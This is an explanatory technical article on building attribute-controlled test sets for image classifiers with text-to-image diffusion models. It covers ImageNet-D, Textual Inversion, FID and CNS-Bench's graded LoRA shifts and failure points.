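# Attribute-controlled test sets made with text-to-image models

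## What is an attribute-controlled test set, and why generate one?

An attribute-controlled test set is a collection of images for testing computer-vision models in which one property of the scene, the attribute, is deliberately varied while the correct answer stays the same. The attribute might be the background, an object's material or surface texture, the artistic style of the picture, or another object nearby. For example, if a model correctly names chairs in ordinary settings but misnames chairs in a swimming pool, the background is probably the cause. Since about 2022, researchers have made many of these sets with text-to-image models, which produce pictures from written descriptions.

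### Classification, shortcuts and the cow on the beach

Most of the models under test are image classifiers, which take an image and return one name from a fixed list. The usual list comes from ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million photographs arranged under the nouns of WordNet, a database of English words. ImageNet's yearly competition began in 2010 and used 1,000 of its categories. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that the photographs came from Flickr and other search engines, and that people gave each one a single correct category. The 2012 edition, which became the standard, has 1.3 million training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images with hidden labels, according to *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014).

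Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the model's first choice is the correct category. Top-5 accuracy is the share for which the correct category is among the model's five best guesses. By 2017 the winning entry had a top-5 error of 2.25%, compared with roughly 5% for a trained human, and the classification contest ended, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

Scores like these don't show which rule a model has learned, because the test photographs come from the same sources as the training photographs and share their regularities. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a toy example. A small network learns to tell stars from moons, but in the training images the stars are always at the top right or bottom left and the moons are in the other two corners. The network does well on new images with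 the same layout but drops to random guessing when the layout changes, so it had learned location. A rule based on shape or on the number of white pixels would have passed the ordinary test just as well.

Location is a shortcut here, meaning a cue that correlates with the label in the training data but does not define it. Many papers call this a "spurious feature". In the best-known real case, cows mostly appear on grass in photographs, so grass predicts "cow" rather well. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) tested a commercial recognition service on a few cow pictures. For cows in an alpine pasture, the service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels were about water, shore and the absence of people, and did not include "cow".

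The same paper goes beyond a few example photographs and measures the problem with camera traps. These are fixed cameras that fire when an animal passes, so the background at each site hardly changes. The classifier's top-1 error was 19.06% at sites it had seen in training and 41.04% at new sites in the same region, with the same species. Any difference between the images a model is trained on and the images it is tested on, such as this change of site, is called a distribution shift.

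### The accuracy drop

The usual measure of the damage is a subtraction:

$$\text{accuracy drop} = \text{accuracy on the reference images} - \text{accuracy on the changed images}$$

The result is in percentage points. Suppose a model sees 200 pictures of cows on grass and names 180 correctly, which is 90%. It then sees 200 pictures of cows on beaches and names 126 correctly, which is 63%. The accuracy drop is 27 points. (A paper could also report this as a relative loss of 30%, or as errors rising from 10% to 37%, so it pays to check which number is on the page. The camera-trap paper reports a 115% increase in error, which is an accuracy drop of 22 points.)

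Attributing the 27-point difference to the beach assumes that the cows, poses, cameras and lighting in the two sets are otherwise alike. If the beach cows are also smaller and further away, distance may explain some of the difference. An unintended change that accompanies the intended one is called a confounding shift, and much of the dispute over generated test sets is about these shifts.

The drop alone is also a poor way to rank models. A model that goes from 95% to 75% loses twice as many points as one that goes from 60% to 50%, but it is still the better model on the changed images.

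### How a diffusion model turns noise into a picture

The generators behind most of these test sets are diffusion models. Training starts with real images. A program adds random noise to an image, a little more at every step, until nothing but noise is left, and a neural network learns to reverse this. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet-E*, a test set of edited photographs, write the noisy image at step *t* as

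$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $x_0$ is the original image, $\epsilon$ is the noise, and $\bar{\alpha}_t$ shrinks towards zero as the step number $t$ increases, so $x_t$ contains less of the image and more of the noise. The network receives $x_t$ and $t$ and is trained to predict $\epsilon$ by minimizing the squared difference between its prediction and the actual noise.

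To make a new picture, the program runs this process in reverse. It starts with pure noise, the network estimates what part of it is noise, and the program removes some of that. The last two steps repeat 25 to 1,000 times.

Running this process on full-size images is slow. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, moved it into a compressed space. One network compresses the image into a small grid of numbers, all the noising and denoising happens on that grid, and another network rebuilds the image from it. With a compression factor of 8, a 512-by-512-pixel image becomes a 64-by-64 grid. Stable Diffusion, the open generator that many of the test sets use, works this way, and *AI-T2I* (2026) still describes it by the same stages.

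A text encoder, which is itself a neural network, turns the words of the prompt into lists of numbers. At each denoising step, the denoising network uses cross-attention: it compares every location in the unfinished picture with every word and takes in more from the words that fit that location best. In a picture of a cat and a bird, *A-STAR* (2023) found that the attention for each animal's word fell on the region where that animal appears.

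The same prompt gives a different picture each time the generator starts from new random noise, so one sentence can yield as many test images as compute allows. The prompt fixes only what it mentions. Other details, such as the cow's breed, the camera angle and the weather, depend on what the generator learned from its training data, which may not resemble ImageNet.

### How different models name an object

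A standard classifier gives one score to each category on its list, and the highest score wins. The list is fixed at training time.

A CLIP-style model instead has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained together on captioned images so that matching images and captions land close to each other in one shared space. To classify an image, someone writes a short description of each category, and the model picks the description closest to the image. *ImageNet-D* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2024), a test set of generated images, uses the template "A photo of a [category]". The model needs no training on the list of categories, and changing the list only takes new descriptions.

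Large vision-language models such as LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 answer questions about images in free text, which is hard to score because "a garden tool" may or may not count as "shovel". Zhang and colleagues instead ask the model to pick the main object in the image from two options, the true category and the wrong category that a CLIP model found most likely. This makes the answers easy to score, but random guessing gets 50%, compared with 0.1% for a classifier with 1,000 categories. Accuracy drops on the two kinds of test are therefore not directly comparable.

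### Older ways to change one attribute

Researchers were varying attributes well before image generators were good enough to help. The most direct method is to take new photographs. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) asked 5,982 paid workers to photograph objects in their own homes for *ObjectNet*. A phone app randomly chose which of four rooms each worker should use, how to turn the object and which of three viewpoints to shoot from, so that models could not use room or angle as clues to the object. Models trained on ImageNet did 40 to 45% worse on ObjectNet than on ImageNet across the 113 categories the two sets share.

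Collecting the photographs took a lot of labour. Workers submitted 95,824, of which 50,000 passed the checks; nearly a quarter of all submissions were pictures of screens. At about a minute and a half per object and ten dollars an hour, the photography alone comes to roughly 2,400 hours and $24,000. The method was also limited to indoor objects that a person could safely pick up and turn, which rules out beds, fire alarms and all animals, including cows.

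Li and colleagues object that ObjectNet's pictures differ from ImageNet's in more than the controlled attributes, so nobody can tell whether the drop in accuracy comes from the attributes or from the change of dataset. An experiment by Barbu and colleagues partly answers this objection. When they trained models further on some ObjectNet images, accuracy rose only slightly, which they take to mean that the difficulty comes from the controls and not from some quirk of the photographs. That seems right, but the comparison is still between two different collections, with no ordinary photograph of the same object as a reference.

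Altering existing photographs avoids this problem, since every changed image can be compared with its original. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C by applying 15 kinds of corruption, including blur, fog, sensor noise and JPEG compression, to the ImageNet validation images at five levels of severity each. A script applies the corruptions, so the set costs almost nothing to make. From AlexNet, which won the ImageNet competition in 2012, to the later ResNets, error on corrupted images fell about in step with error on clean images. Measured by how much accuracy each model lost under corruption, robustness if anything got slightly worse. ImageNet-C cannot change the content of a scene, for example by moving a cow off the grass.

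*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) introduced Stylized-ImageNet, which repaints each ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting. This keeps the large shapes but removes textures such as fur, bark and skin. A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet fell from 92.9% top-5 accuracy on the original images to 16.4% on the repainted ones. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images reached 79.0% on them, so most still carry enough information to identify the object. In a separate experiment, the researchers combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline with an elephant's skin. Among answers that matched one of the two cues, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, while the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 chose the texture 77.9% of the time. Style transfer repaints the whole image, including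 the background, so it can't change the setting alone.

To vary backgrounds, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, cut the objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds from other photographs. The resulting set, ImageNet-9, is named after its nine broad classes (dog, bird, vehicle and so on). The classes are broad because too few ImageNet pictures had the object outlines marked.

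Pasting an object onto a new background leaves rough edges and wrong shadows, which could hurt a model whatever the background shows. To control for this, the researchers made two pasted versions: Mixed-Same, with a background from another picture of the same class, and Mixed-Rand, with a background from a random class. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet scored 96.2% on the originals, 82.3% on Mixed-Same and 76.3% on Mixed-Rand. Only the 6-point gap between the two pasted versions can fairly count as reliance on a background that matches the class, because the drop of almost 20 points from the originals also includes the effect of pasting. Across the ImageNet-trained models, this gap ranged from 6 to 14 points. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) still uses such pairs, matched object by object, to test whether classifiers rely on the background. But the control cancels the artifacts only on average,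 the pictures look pasted, and the backgrounds are limited to those already in ImageNet photographs.

Another option is to search for existing pictures, either with an engine such as Bing or in LAION, a huge collection of captioned web images. This is quick, and the photographs are mostly real. Vendrow, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Dataset Interfaces*, compared these sources and found that search often fails on uncommon combinations, because it can only return what people have photographed and put online. Crowd workers judged that pictures from LAION usually showed the requested setting but more often lacked the requested object. Search results also bring confounding shifts. For example, a Bing query for plates with utensils returns mostly empty plates, while the plates in ImageNet tend to have food on them.

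So the methods all struggle with roughly the same cases, combinations that are rare in the world. Shortcuts also cause errors in these cases, since a model that relies on grass to recognize cows does well until a cow appears somewhere else. Three-dimensional rendering can place any object in any setting, but it needs a 3D model of each object, and the results often don't look like photographs. A text-to-image model needs only a sentence describing the image. For ImageNet-D, Zhang and colleagues crossed 113 object categories with 547 backgrounds, textures and materials, which makes nearly 62,000 combinations, more than the number of photographs in ObjectNet.

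### Two claims from one number

Suppose a model loses 27 points on generated pictures of cows on beaches. The narrower claim, that this model fails when the background changes from grass to beach, holds only if the pictures still show cows and nothing else that matters differs between the two sets. People can check both conditions by looking at the images and choosing the right reference set.

The broader claim, that the model will fail in use, requires everything the narrower claim does, plus a link to real photographs and some idea of how often the change occurs. Hendrycks and Dietterich define robustness as average accuracy over possible corruptions, each weighted by its frequency in the real world. If one cow photograph in a hundred comes from a beach, the 27-point drop lowers the model's overall accuracy on cows by about a quarter of a point. For an app that monitors cattle on coastal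 land, the loss might be most of the 27 points. Hendrycks and Dietterich's summary score nevertheless gives all 15 corruptions equal weight, although frost on a lens and JPEG compression surely occur at very different rates.

Barbu and colleagues warned in 2019 that results on datasets of real photographs are a limited guide to the results users will get on their own tasks. With generated images, a model may also fail because of something only a generator produces. Supporting a claim about real photographs requires either finding the same failure in real photographs of the same change or showing that models that score better on generated images also score better on real ones.

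## How are test images generated from a prompt, and do they match the original dataset?

The simplest way to make an attribute-controlled test set is to have a program fill a prompt template with an object and an attribute, then generate an image from the prompt with a text-to-image model. Zhang and colleagues began this way when they made ImageNet-D. They paired the 113 object categories that ImageNet and ObjectNet share with attributes from Broden, a dataset of images labeled with scenes, textures, materials and other visual concepts.

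| Attribute | Number | Template | Example | Prompts for 113 categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 468 | A [category] in the [background] | A backpack in the wheat field | 52,884 |
| Texture | 47 | A [texture] [category] | A knitted backpack | 5,311 |
| Material | 32 | A [category] made of [material] | A backpack made of leather | 3,616 |

Nearly 86% of the 61,811 prompts are about backgrounds, so an average over all of them would mostly reflect backgrounds.

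The generator is version 2.1 of Stable Diffusion. Zhang and colleagues write the step as

$$\text{Image}(C, N) = \text{Stable Diffusion}(\text{Prompt}(C, N))$$

where *C* is the category and *N* the attribute. The correct answer for the picture is simply *C*, the category in the prompt, and nobody looks at the picture to decide this. That keeps the method cheap, but it also means that if the generator draws a wheat field and leaves out the backpack, the label is still "backpack", and a classifier that answers sensibly gets it wrong. People have to catch such images later.

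One reason to combine every object with every attribute is to produce pairs that hardly anyone would photograph, such as a bench in a swimming pool. The attributes are less separate than they appear in the table. For example, "knitted" is listed as a texture, but a knitted backpack also differs from a nylon one in material and probably has a softer shape.

### What the prompt leaves open

A template fixes the object and one attribute and leaves the rest to the generator, which can make test results very misleading. Vendrow and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for "a photo of a plate in the grass" and gave the images to a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, which classified 2% of them correctly. This result can't be attributed to the grass alone, because ImageNet's plates usually hold food, while Stable Diffusion, like the Bing search described earlier, returns almost only empty plates, even when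 the prompt is just "a photo of a plate". The missing food, a second difference from ImageNet that wasn't in the prompt, is a confounding shift.

To separate the two changes, they generated images of plates that look like ImageNet's and then changed one thing at a time.

| Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plates matched to ImageNet | 90% |
| Matched plates in the grass | 75% |
| Matched plates, empty | 6% |
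| Plain Stable Diffusion, "in the grass" | 2% |

Grass lowers the classifier's accuracy by 15 points, while an empty plate lowers it by 84. The 2% accuracy reflects the classifier's failure on empty plates and doesn't measure the effect of grass.

Keeping the plain prompts and using the same generator's "a photo of a plate" as the reference doesn't work here, because adding grass can't lower accuracy much when it is already near zero. Suppose those plain plates, being empty, score about 6%, like the matched empty ones. Adding grass would then lower accuracy by only 4 points and look almost harmless. The same flawed pictures would give a drop of either 88 points or 4, depending on the reference, when the drop on matched plates is 15.

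Vendrow and colleagues also photographed a real plate, with and without food, on a table and in the grass, and ran the classifier on the photographs. They interpreted the results as confirming that emptiness was the cause. This very small check covers four situations for one kind of object, and the evidence is the predicted label under each picture. It supports the diagnosis for plates but doesn't give a failure rate or show how often the same thing happens in other classes.

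Among images matched to ImageNet, "plate with blueberries" also caused a large drop, so the shortcut may be cooked meals more than food in general. The problem does not seem limited to plates, since an empty stage with no audience had a similar effect on the class "stage".

### How large the mismatch is across ImageNet

Marwood, Baluja and Alon (2023), in *Diversity and Diffusion*, measured the mismatch between generated images and the original dataset across all 1,000 ImageNet classes. They trained a ResNet-RS-152 classifier on ImageNet photographs, and it scored 80.8% on the validation photographs. They then generated 50 test images per class with Stable Diffusion 1.5, using each class's WordNet description as the prompt and asking for no particular attribute. The classifier scored 68.5% on these images, so switching from photographs to generated images lowered its accuracy by 12.3 points.

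Part of this loss comes from the wording of the prompts. ImageNet's "drake" is a duck, but the generator produced the musician. ImageNet's "whiskey jug" photographs show clay jars with distinctive labels, a much narrower group than the words suggest. WordNet descriptions also list synonyms, and a prompt that names a chameleon twice tends to produce two chameleons. Marwood and colleagues looked through the 300 classes with the lowest accuracy and reworded the prompts for 105 of them. Accuracy rose to 72.2%, still leaving a gap of 8.6 points. For a few classes there was no obvious rewording that would have helped, because the generated "hammers" were mostly nonsensical objects and the "nails" were screws, nuts and bolts.

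Generator settings also affect the results. Stable Diffusion has a guidance scale, a number that controls how strongly the prompt steers each picture. At the default of 7.5, the pictures look well lit, strongly coloured and professionally composed, which ImageNet's photographs mostly don't. When Marwood and colleagues lowered the scale to 2.5, the pictures became more varied and the classifier's accuracy fell from 72.2% to 59.2%. That 13-point drop is almost as large as the one grass caused in the plate example, even though the guidance scale is unrelated to any attribute under test.

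Lower guidance brings the images closer to ImageNet in variety but further from it in accuracy, so it isn't obvious which setting matches better. Marwood and colleagues measured variety as the average squared distance between each image and the centre of its class in a CLIP model's embedding space. This was 1.23 × 10⁻⁵ at the default guidance, 2.05 × 10⁻⁵ at the lower guidance and 2.98 × 10⁻⁵ for real ImageNet photographs. Some of the extra variety surely comes from badly drawn images, since low guidance also makes images less coherent.

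At a minimum, the reference and changed images should come from the same generator with the same settings, so that this kind of loss affects both terms of the subtraction. The plates show that this is not enough when the generator represents the object incorrectly.

### Textual Inversion: a new word for each class

Someone who notices that generated plates don't match ImageNet's can change the prompt to "a plate of food". But ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and many of the differences are hard to put into words. Vendrow and colleagues cite the columns on ImageNet's arch bridges and its particular subspecies of wolf. They use Textual Inversion, which finds the right description by optimization.

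The list of numbers that stands for a word in the text encoder is called its embedding. Textual Inversion adds one invented word to the vocabulary, here written S_plate, and searches for the embedding that makes the word mean "plates as ImageNet shows them". For each class, the procedure is as follows:

1. Take the ImageNet training photographs of the class and pair them with a sentence that contains the new word, such as "a photo of a S_plate".
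2. Freeze every weight in the generator. Only the embedding of the new word, *v*, can change.
3. Pick a photograph, add a random amount of noise, and let the frozen network estimate the noise with the sentence as its guide.
4. Measure the squared error of the estimate and adjust *v* slightly to reduce it.

Vendrow and colleagues repeat the adjustment 3,000 times per class. In symbols, the search is for

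$$v_* = \arg\min_{v}\; \mathbb{E}_{x_0,\,\epsilon,\,t}\,\big\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,\, t,\, c(v)) \big\rVert^2$$

where $x_t$ is the noisy photograph at step $t$, $\epsilon$ is the noise, $\epsilon_\theta$ is the frozen network's estimate of it, and $c(v)$ is the encoded sentence. This is the same objective that trained the generator in the first place. In the original training the network's weights moved to fit millions of captions, whereas here the network stays put and a single word moves to fit one class.

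If a photograph shows a plate of pasta under heavy noise, the network will estimate the noise better when the sentence leads it towards a plate with food than towards an empty one. Over many photographs, the embedding shifts towards whatever they have in common, including the food.

The new word can then be used in a prompt like any other. For example, "A photo of a S_plate in the grass" is meant to produce an ImageNet-style plate in a setting that is rare or absent in ImageNet. Vendrow and colleagues ran the procedure for all 1,000 classes and published the resulting words as ImageNet\*. Anyone can use these words in new prompts to test changes that the original experiments didn't cover. The method also produced plausible images for an aircraft dataset and a pet-breed dataset. Because class names in these datasets can be as unhelpful as "E-170", the search for new words started from "airplane"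 and "pet".

An alternative technique, DreamBooth, adjusts the weights of the whole generator. It can capture a subject more fully, but it may also make the generator worse at drawing other things. For a test set, that harm would outweigh the benefit, because the generator also has to draw backgrounds such as grass and snow and styles such as oil painting.

The embedding that Textual Inversion learns captures whatever the class photographs share, whether or not it defines the class. This is the aim when the photographs show food on plates. But if nearly all photographs of an animal show it in water, the embedding probably encodes water too, which works against a prompt such as "in the forest". Because one embedding represents the whole class, some of the variety among the photographs may also be lost.

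### How close the match gets

Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) used the same technique in *CNS-Bench*, a benchmark whose images change gradually, and tested whether it helps. They generated images of 100 randomly chosen ImageNet classes with Stable Diffusion, once with the ordinary class names and once with learned words, and compared both sets with ImageNet in two ways.

A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet scored 68% on pictures of 100 classes made from the class names and 74% on pictures made from learned words. A ResNet-50 in the same paper scored 80.2% on validation photographs of all 1,000 classes. If that figure roughly holds for these 100 classes, using learned words instead of class names closes about half of the accuracy gap between generated pictures and photographs.

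The other was the Fréchet Inception distance, or FID, a common measure of how much two collections of images differ. Inception is a classifier trained on ImageNet. Both collections go through it, and each image comes out as a list of numbers from the network's second-to-last layer. The measure describes each collection by the average of these lists, $\mu$, and by their covariance, $\Sigma$, which records how the numbers spread and vary together. The distance between collections *X* and *Y* is then

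$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_X - \mu_Y \rVert^2 + \mathrm{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_X + \Sigma_Y - 2(\Sigma_X \Sigma_Y)^{1/2}\right)$$

The first term grows when the typical images differ, and the second grows when the collections vary by different amounts or in different ways. A lower score means the collections are more alike, and zero means that their averages and covariances match exactly. The score has no natural unit, so it is only useful for comparing collections against the same reference. Using learned words lowered the score from 33.8 to 27.1, or about 20%.

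That is a modest improvement. FID also doesn't show which feature is off, and a collection could have a respectable FID while all its plates are empty, because plates are only one class among many. Marwood and colleagues tried the same formula with CLIP embeddings in place of Inception's and found that only the first term tracked classifier accuracy. The classifier's accuracy on unchanged images is probably a more useful check for a test set, especially when measured class by class, which would have shown the problem with plates at once.

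Dünkel and colleagues concede that confounders remain even with learned words. They trace these to biases in CLIP's training data and say that a failure can't always be attributed to the intended change alone.

### Twenty-three changes to ImageNet

With the learned words, Vendrow and colleagues built a benchmark of 23 shifts, each of them one change to the prompt:

- six settings (grass, beach, forest, water, road, rocks)
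- three kinds of weather (snow, rain, fog)
- four kinds of light (bright sunlight, dusk, night, studio lighting)
- five colours of the object (blue, green, red, yellow, orange)
- two companions (a person, a flower)
- three styles (oil painting, pencil sketch, embroidery)

The reference for every shift is a set of images generated from the prompt "a photo of a S_class", not ImageNet photographs. An automatic filter based on CLIP removes images that seem to lack the object or the change. Vendrow and colleagues then keep only the classes with at least five images left, average the accuracy over those classes, and subtract it from the accuracy on the same classes in the reference set. Using the same classes keeps each comparison fair, but the mix of classes may differ between shifts. For example, only a third of the "embroidery" images survived the filter, so that shift may cover different classes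 from "in the grass". Comparisons between shifts are therefore less exact than comparisons within one.

They tested many ImageNet classifiers and describe each shift with two numbers, impact and slope. The impact is the accuracy drop averaged over all the classifiers. To get the slope, they plot each classifier's accuracy on the changed images against its accuracy on the reference images and fit a straight line through the points. The slope of that line measures how much of an improvement on the reference images carries over to the changed ones.

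An invented example shows why both the average drop and the slope are useful. Suppose two classifiers score 70% and 90% on the reference images, and two shifts each lower their average accuracy by 10 points. If the first shift has a slope of 1, the classifiers score 60% and 80% on the changed images, so the better model keeps its whole lead. If the second has a slope of 0.5, they score 65% and 75%, so the better model loses 15 points and the weaker one only 5. Switching to a better ImageNet model would therefore help less under the second shift.

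Vendrow and colleagues found this kind of difference between "in the water" and "studio lighting", which had similar impacts but a higher slope for water. More generally, lighting changes had lower slopes than background changes, and changes to the object, such as making it red, had slopes in between. Pencil sketch and embroidery were far from all the other shifts on both measures. The paper shows the impacts and slopes only as points on a graph, so their order is clearer than their sizes.

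Vendrow and colleagues do not explain why lighting and background shifts differ. One possible explanation is that ImageNet shows the same object against many backgrounds, so a model can only do well on it by learning to separate objects from their surroundings to some extent, which also helps when the background is grass or water. Doing well on ImageNet may depend much less on coping with unusual light. Another possible explanation is that a request for "studio lighting" probably changes more than the light, since studio pictures tend to have blank backdrops and carefully posed objects. If the better models rely more on the usual surroundings and poses, they will lose more points than the weaker ones, and the slope will be low for reasons that have little to do with light. Learned words don't prevent this, because they only describe the object, and the confounding shift would come from the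 words for the change. Real photographs of the same objects under ordinary and studio light would help settle the question.

### Do newer generators match better?

ImageNet-D uses Stable Diffusion 2.1 and CNS-Bench uses Stable Diffusion 2.0, both now old. Later generators follow prompts more closely and produce more convincing images, so one might expect the mismatch with the original dataset to shrink by itself.

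Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026), in *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, found something close to the opposite. They had each of thirteen open generators, released between 2022 and 2025, make 500 images for each of 200 ImageNet classes, using only the class name as the prompt. They then trained a ResNet-50 on each generator's images and tested it on real ImageNet photographs. Their subject was training data, but the experiment also measures how much of the real variety the generated images cover, since a classifier trained only on a narrow range of pictures will fail on the rest.

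| Source of training images | Accuracy on real photographs | Accuracy on new images from the same generator |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 73.0% | – |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) | 45.5% | 79.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 (2024) | 39.4% | 92.6% |
| Flux-dev (2024) | 19.3% | 95.5% |
| Qwen-Image (2025) | 9.9% | 97.9% |

The decline isn't perfectly smooth across all thirteen, but the trend is clear. As the generators got better at following prompts, the images they made from just a class name became easier to tell apart and less like the range of real photographs. Adamkiewicz and colleagues note that newer models often put the object in the centre, in clear view, against a blurry or plain background.

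A generator that follows prompts closely should draw the plate and the grass more reliably, so fewer images will lack one or the other. But if its ordinary plate sits on a plain backdrop, adding grass also makes the background busier, and the accuracy drop will include the effects of both changes. Classifiers trained on real photographs are also relatively accurate on these tidy images, which could raise the reference accuracy and make the drop look larger.

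Longer prompts help generated images match the original dataset. Adamkiewicz and colleagues had a language model describe real ImageNet photographs in two or three sentences and used the descriptions as prompts. The resulting images covered more of the variety in the real photographs, and classifiers trained on them improved. Like Textual Inversion, this method adds information from the original photographs to the prompt, so it requires those photographs.

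Neither method is likely to repair fine texture. Adamkiewicz and colleagues passed real photographs through the compression and rebuilding networks of Stable Diffusion 1.5, without generating anything new, and trained a classifier on the rebuilt versions. It was 70.5% accurate on untouched photographs, compared with 73.0% for a classifier trained on the originals. When they kept only the fine detail in the images, accuracy fell from 51.6% to 37.6%, and Flux's networks did no better. Detailed captions barely improved texture either. Textual Inversion freezes these networks along with the rest of the generator, so it can put the right food on a plate but can't restore detail lost in rebuilding. This matters more for ImageNet-D's texture and material prompts, which test the object's surface, than for its background prompts.

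## How is the strength of a change controlled?

The prompts described so far either include snow or leave it out. Real snow ranges from a few flakes to a thick cover over the whole animal, and a single accuracy drop for "snow" mixes these cases in whatever proportion the generator draws them. Two classifiers could both lose 15 points on snowy images even though one fails in a light dusting and the other only when snow hides most of the animal. This difference matters when choosing a model for a city with mild winters.

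Writing "light snow" or "heavy snow" into the prompt isn't enough to control the strength of a change. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) point out in *Concept Sliders* that changing the prompt often alters the whole structure of the image, so the dogs in light and heavy snow may be different dogs in different poses. *Structure-retained low-rank adapters for weather synthesis* (2026) also reports that text prompts alone give too little control over the weather in a scene for systematic robustness tests.

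### A generator with a dial

For CNS-Bench, Dünkel and colleagues adapted a technique from Gandikota and colleagues that gives the generator something like a dial. It relies on a LoRA adapter (short for low-rank adaptation), a small set of extra weights trained on top of a frozen network. If one layer of the network holds its weights in a matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, the adapter changes the layer to

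$$W = W_0 + \alpha\,BA$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and $r$ is much smaller than $d$ or $k$. A layer of 1,000 by 1,000 has a million weights, while an adapter with $r = 4$ has only 8,000. Training adjusts only $A$ and $B$. The number $\alpha$ stays free, so anyone can later make the change weaker or stronger without training again. The small size also keeps the change narrow: when Gandikota and colleagues dropped the low-rank restriction, control became less precise and the images got worse.

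Dünkel and colleagues write the same thing for all the generator's weights at once, with a scale $s$ as the dial:

$$\theta^* = \theta + s\cdot\theta_{\text{LoRA}}$$

At $s = 0$ this is the original generator, and the intended change should grow with $s$.

The adapter has to learn what snow adds to a picture of, say, a hen. Let $c$ stand for the text "hen" and $c_+$ for "hen in heavy snow", with the learned ImageNet word in place of "hen". During training, the adapted network receives only $c$, and the adapter's weights move to reduce the squared difference between its noise estimate and this target:

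$$\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c) + \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c_+)$$

Both terms come from the frozen generator. The second pulls the estimate towards a snowy hen, so the network learns to draw snow when the prompt doesn't mention it. The formula is probably shorthand, because the sum of two full noise estimates, as written, would be about twice as large as the noise in the picture. Gandikota and colleagues instead add a difference, $\eta\,[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c_+) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c_-)]$, where $c_-$ describes the opposite attribute and $\eta$ sets the strength during training. Dünkel and colleagues describe their adapter as capturing the direction between the two texts, which a difference would give.

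One way to control the strength of a change is to train a separate adapter for every pair of class and shift. This took 1,400 adapters, each needing one to two hours of computing. Moving the prompt's embedding gradually from one text towards another needs less computing and worked for some classes. For others, it changed the layout, produced unrealistic pictures or failed to increase the shift steadily.

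### Why the adapter starts late

A diffusion model settles the rough layout of a picture in its first denoising steps and fills in surfaces and detail later. An adapter that is active from the start can therefore move, turn or replace the object in the picture. Dünkel and colleagues turn the adapter on only after the first quarter of the steps. With 100 steps and the same starting noise, all versions of a picture are identical up to step 25, and the adapter's scale affects only the steps after that.

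This makes the versions comparable but narrows the test. A real plush hen has a different shape from a live one, while a plush hen made with this method roughly keeps the outline of the original. Dünkel and colleagues count that as an advantage over ImageNet-R, a collection of artistic renditions of ImageNet objects where shape and viewpoint change heavily along with style. But a test of whether a classifier recognizes real toys or sculptures needs to include the change in shape.

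### The failure point

With graded images one can ask when a classifier first goes wrong. Dünkel and colleagues define the failure point of an image as the smallest scale at which the classifier $f$ gives an answer other than the true class $c$:

$$s_{\text{fail}} = \min\{\,s : f(X(s)) \neq c\,\}$$

Here $X(s)$ is the picture at scale $s$. Three invented images, tested at the six scales of CNS-Bench, show how it works:

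| Image | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | Failure point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hen | right | right | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | 1.5 |
| Canoe | right | right | right | right | right | right | none |
| Lion | right | right | wrong | right | wrong | wrong | 1 |

The lion's failure point is 1, although the classifier gets it right again at 1.5. Accuracy at scale 1.5 is therefore two out of three, even though two of the three images have failed at that scale or a lower one. The hen's true failure point is somewhere between 1 and 1.5, since nobody tested the scales in between. Counting how many images first fail at each scale gives a failure point distribution, which shows whether a classifier degrades gradually or all at once.

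### The test and its results

CNS-Bench covers 100 ImageNet classes and 14 shifts. Eight are styles (cartoon, plush toy, pencil sketch, painting, sculpture, graffiti, video game and tattoo) and six are weather or air conditions (heavy snow, rain, fog, smog, dust and sandstorm). Each picture has an unchanged version and versions at five severities, from 0.5 to 2.5. Dünkel and colleagues generated 420,000 images and kept 192,168 after an automatic filter removed out-of-class images. They tested more than 40 classifiers, which had to choose among all 1,000 ImageNet categories.

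To summarize a model in one number they use the relative corruption error, which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced with ImageNet-C. With $E_s$ as the error at scale $s$, it is

$$\text{rCE} = \frac{\sum_s (E_s - E_0)}{\sum_s (E_s^{\text{AlexNet}} - E_0^{\text{AlexNet}})}$$

for each shift, averaged over the shifts. A value of 1 means that the model loses as much accuracy as AlexNet does, and lower is better. The table gives this number with the accuracies behind it, averaged over all shifts, for five models of comparable size trained on the same ImageNet photographs.

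| Model | Scale 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | rCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VMamba (state-space model) | 91% | 91% | 89% | 85% | 80% | 0.574 |
| DeiT3 (transformer, modern training) | 91% | 90% | 88% | 84% | 79% | 0.610 |
| ConvNeXt (modern convolutional network) | 93% | 92% | 89% | 85% | 79% | 0.686 |
| ResNet-152 (older convolutional network) | 89% | 88% | 85% | 80% | 73% | 0.790 |
| ViT (plain vision transformer) | 87% | 86% | 82% | 77% | 69% | 0.926 |

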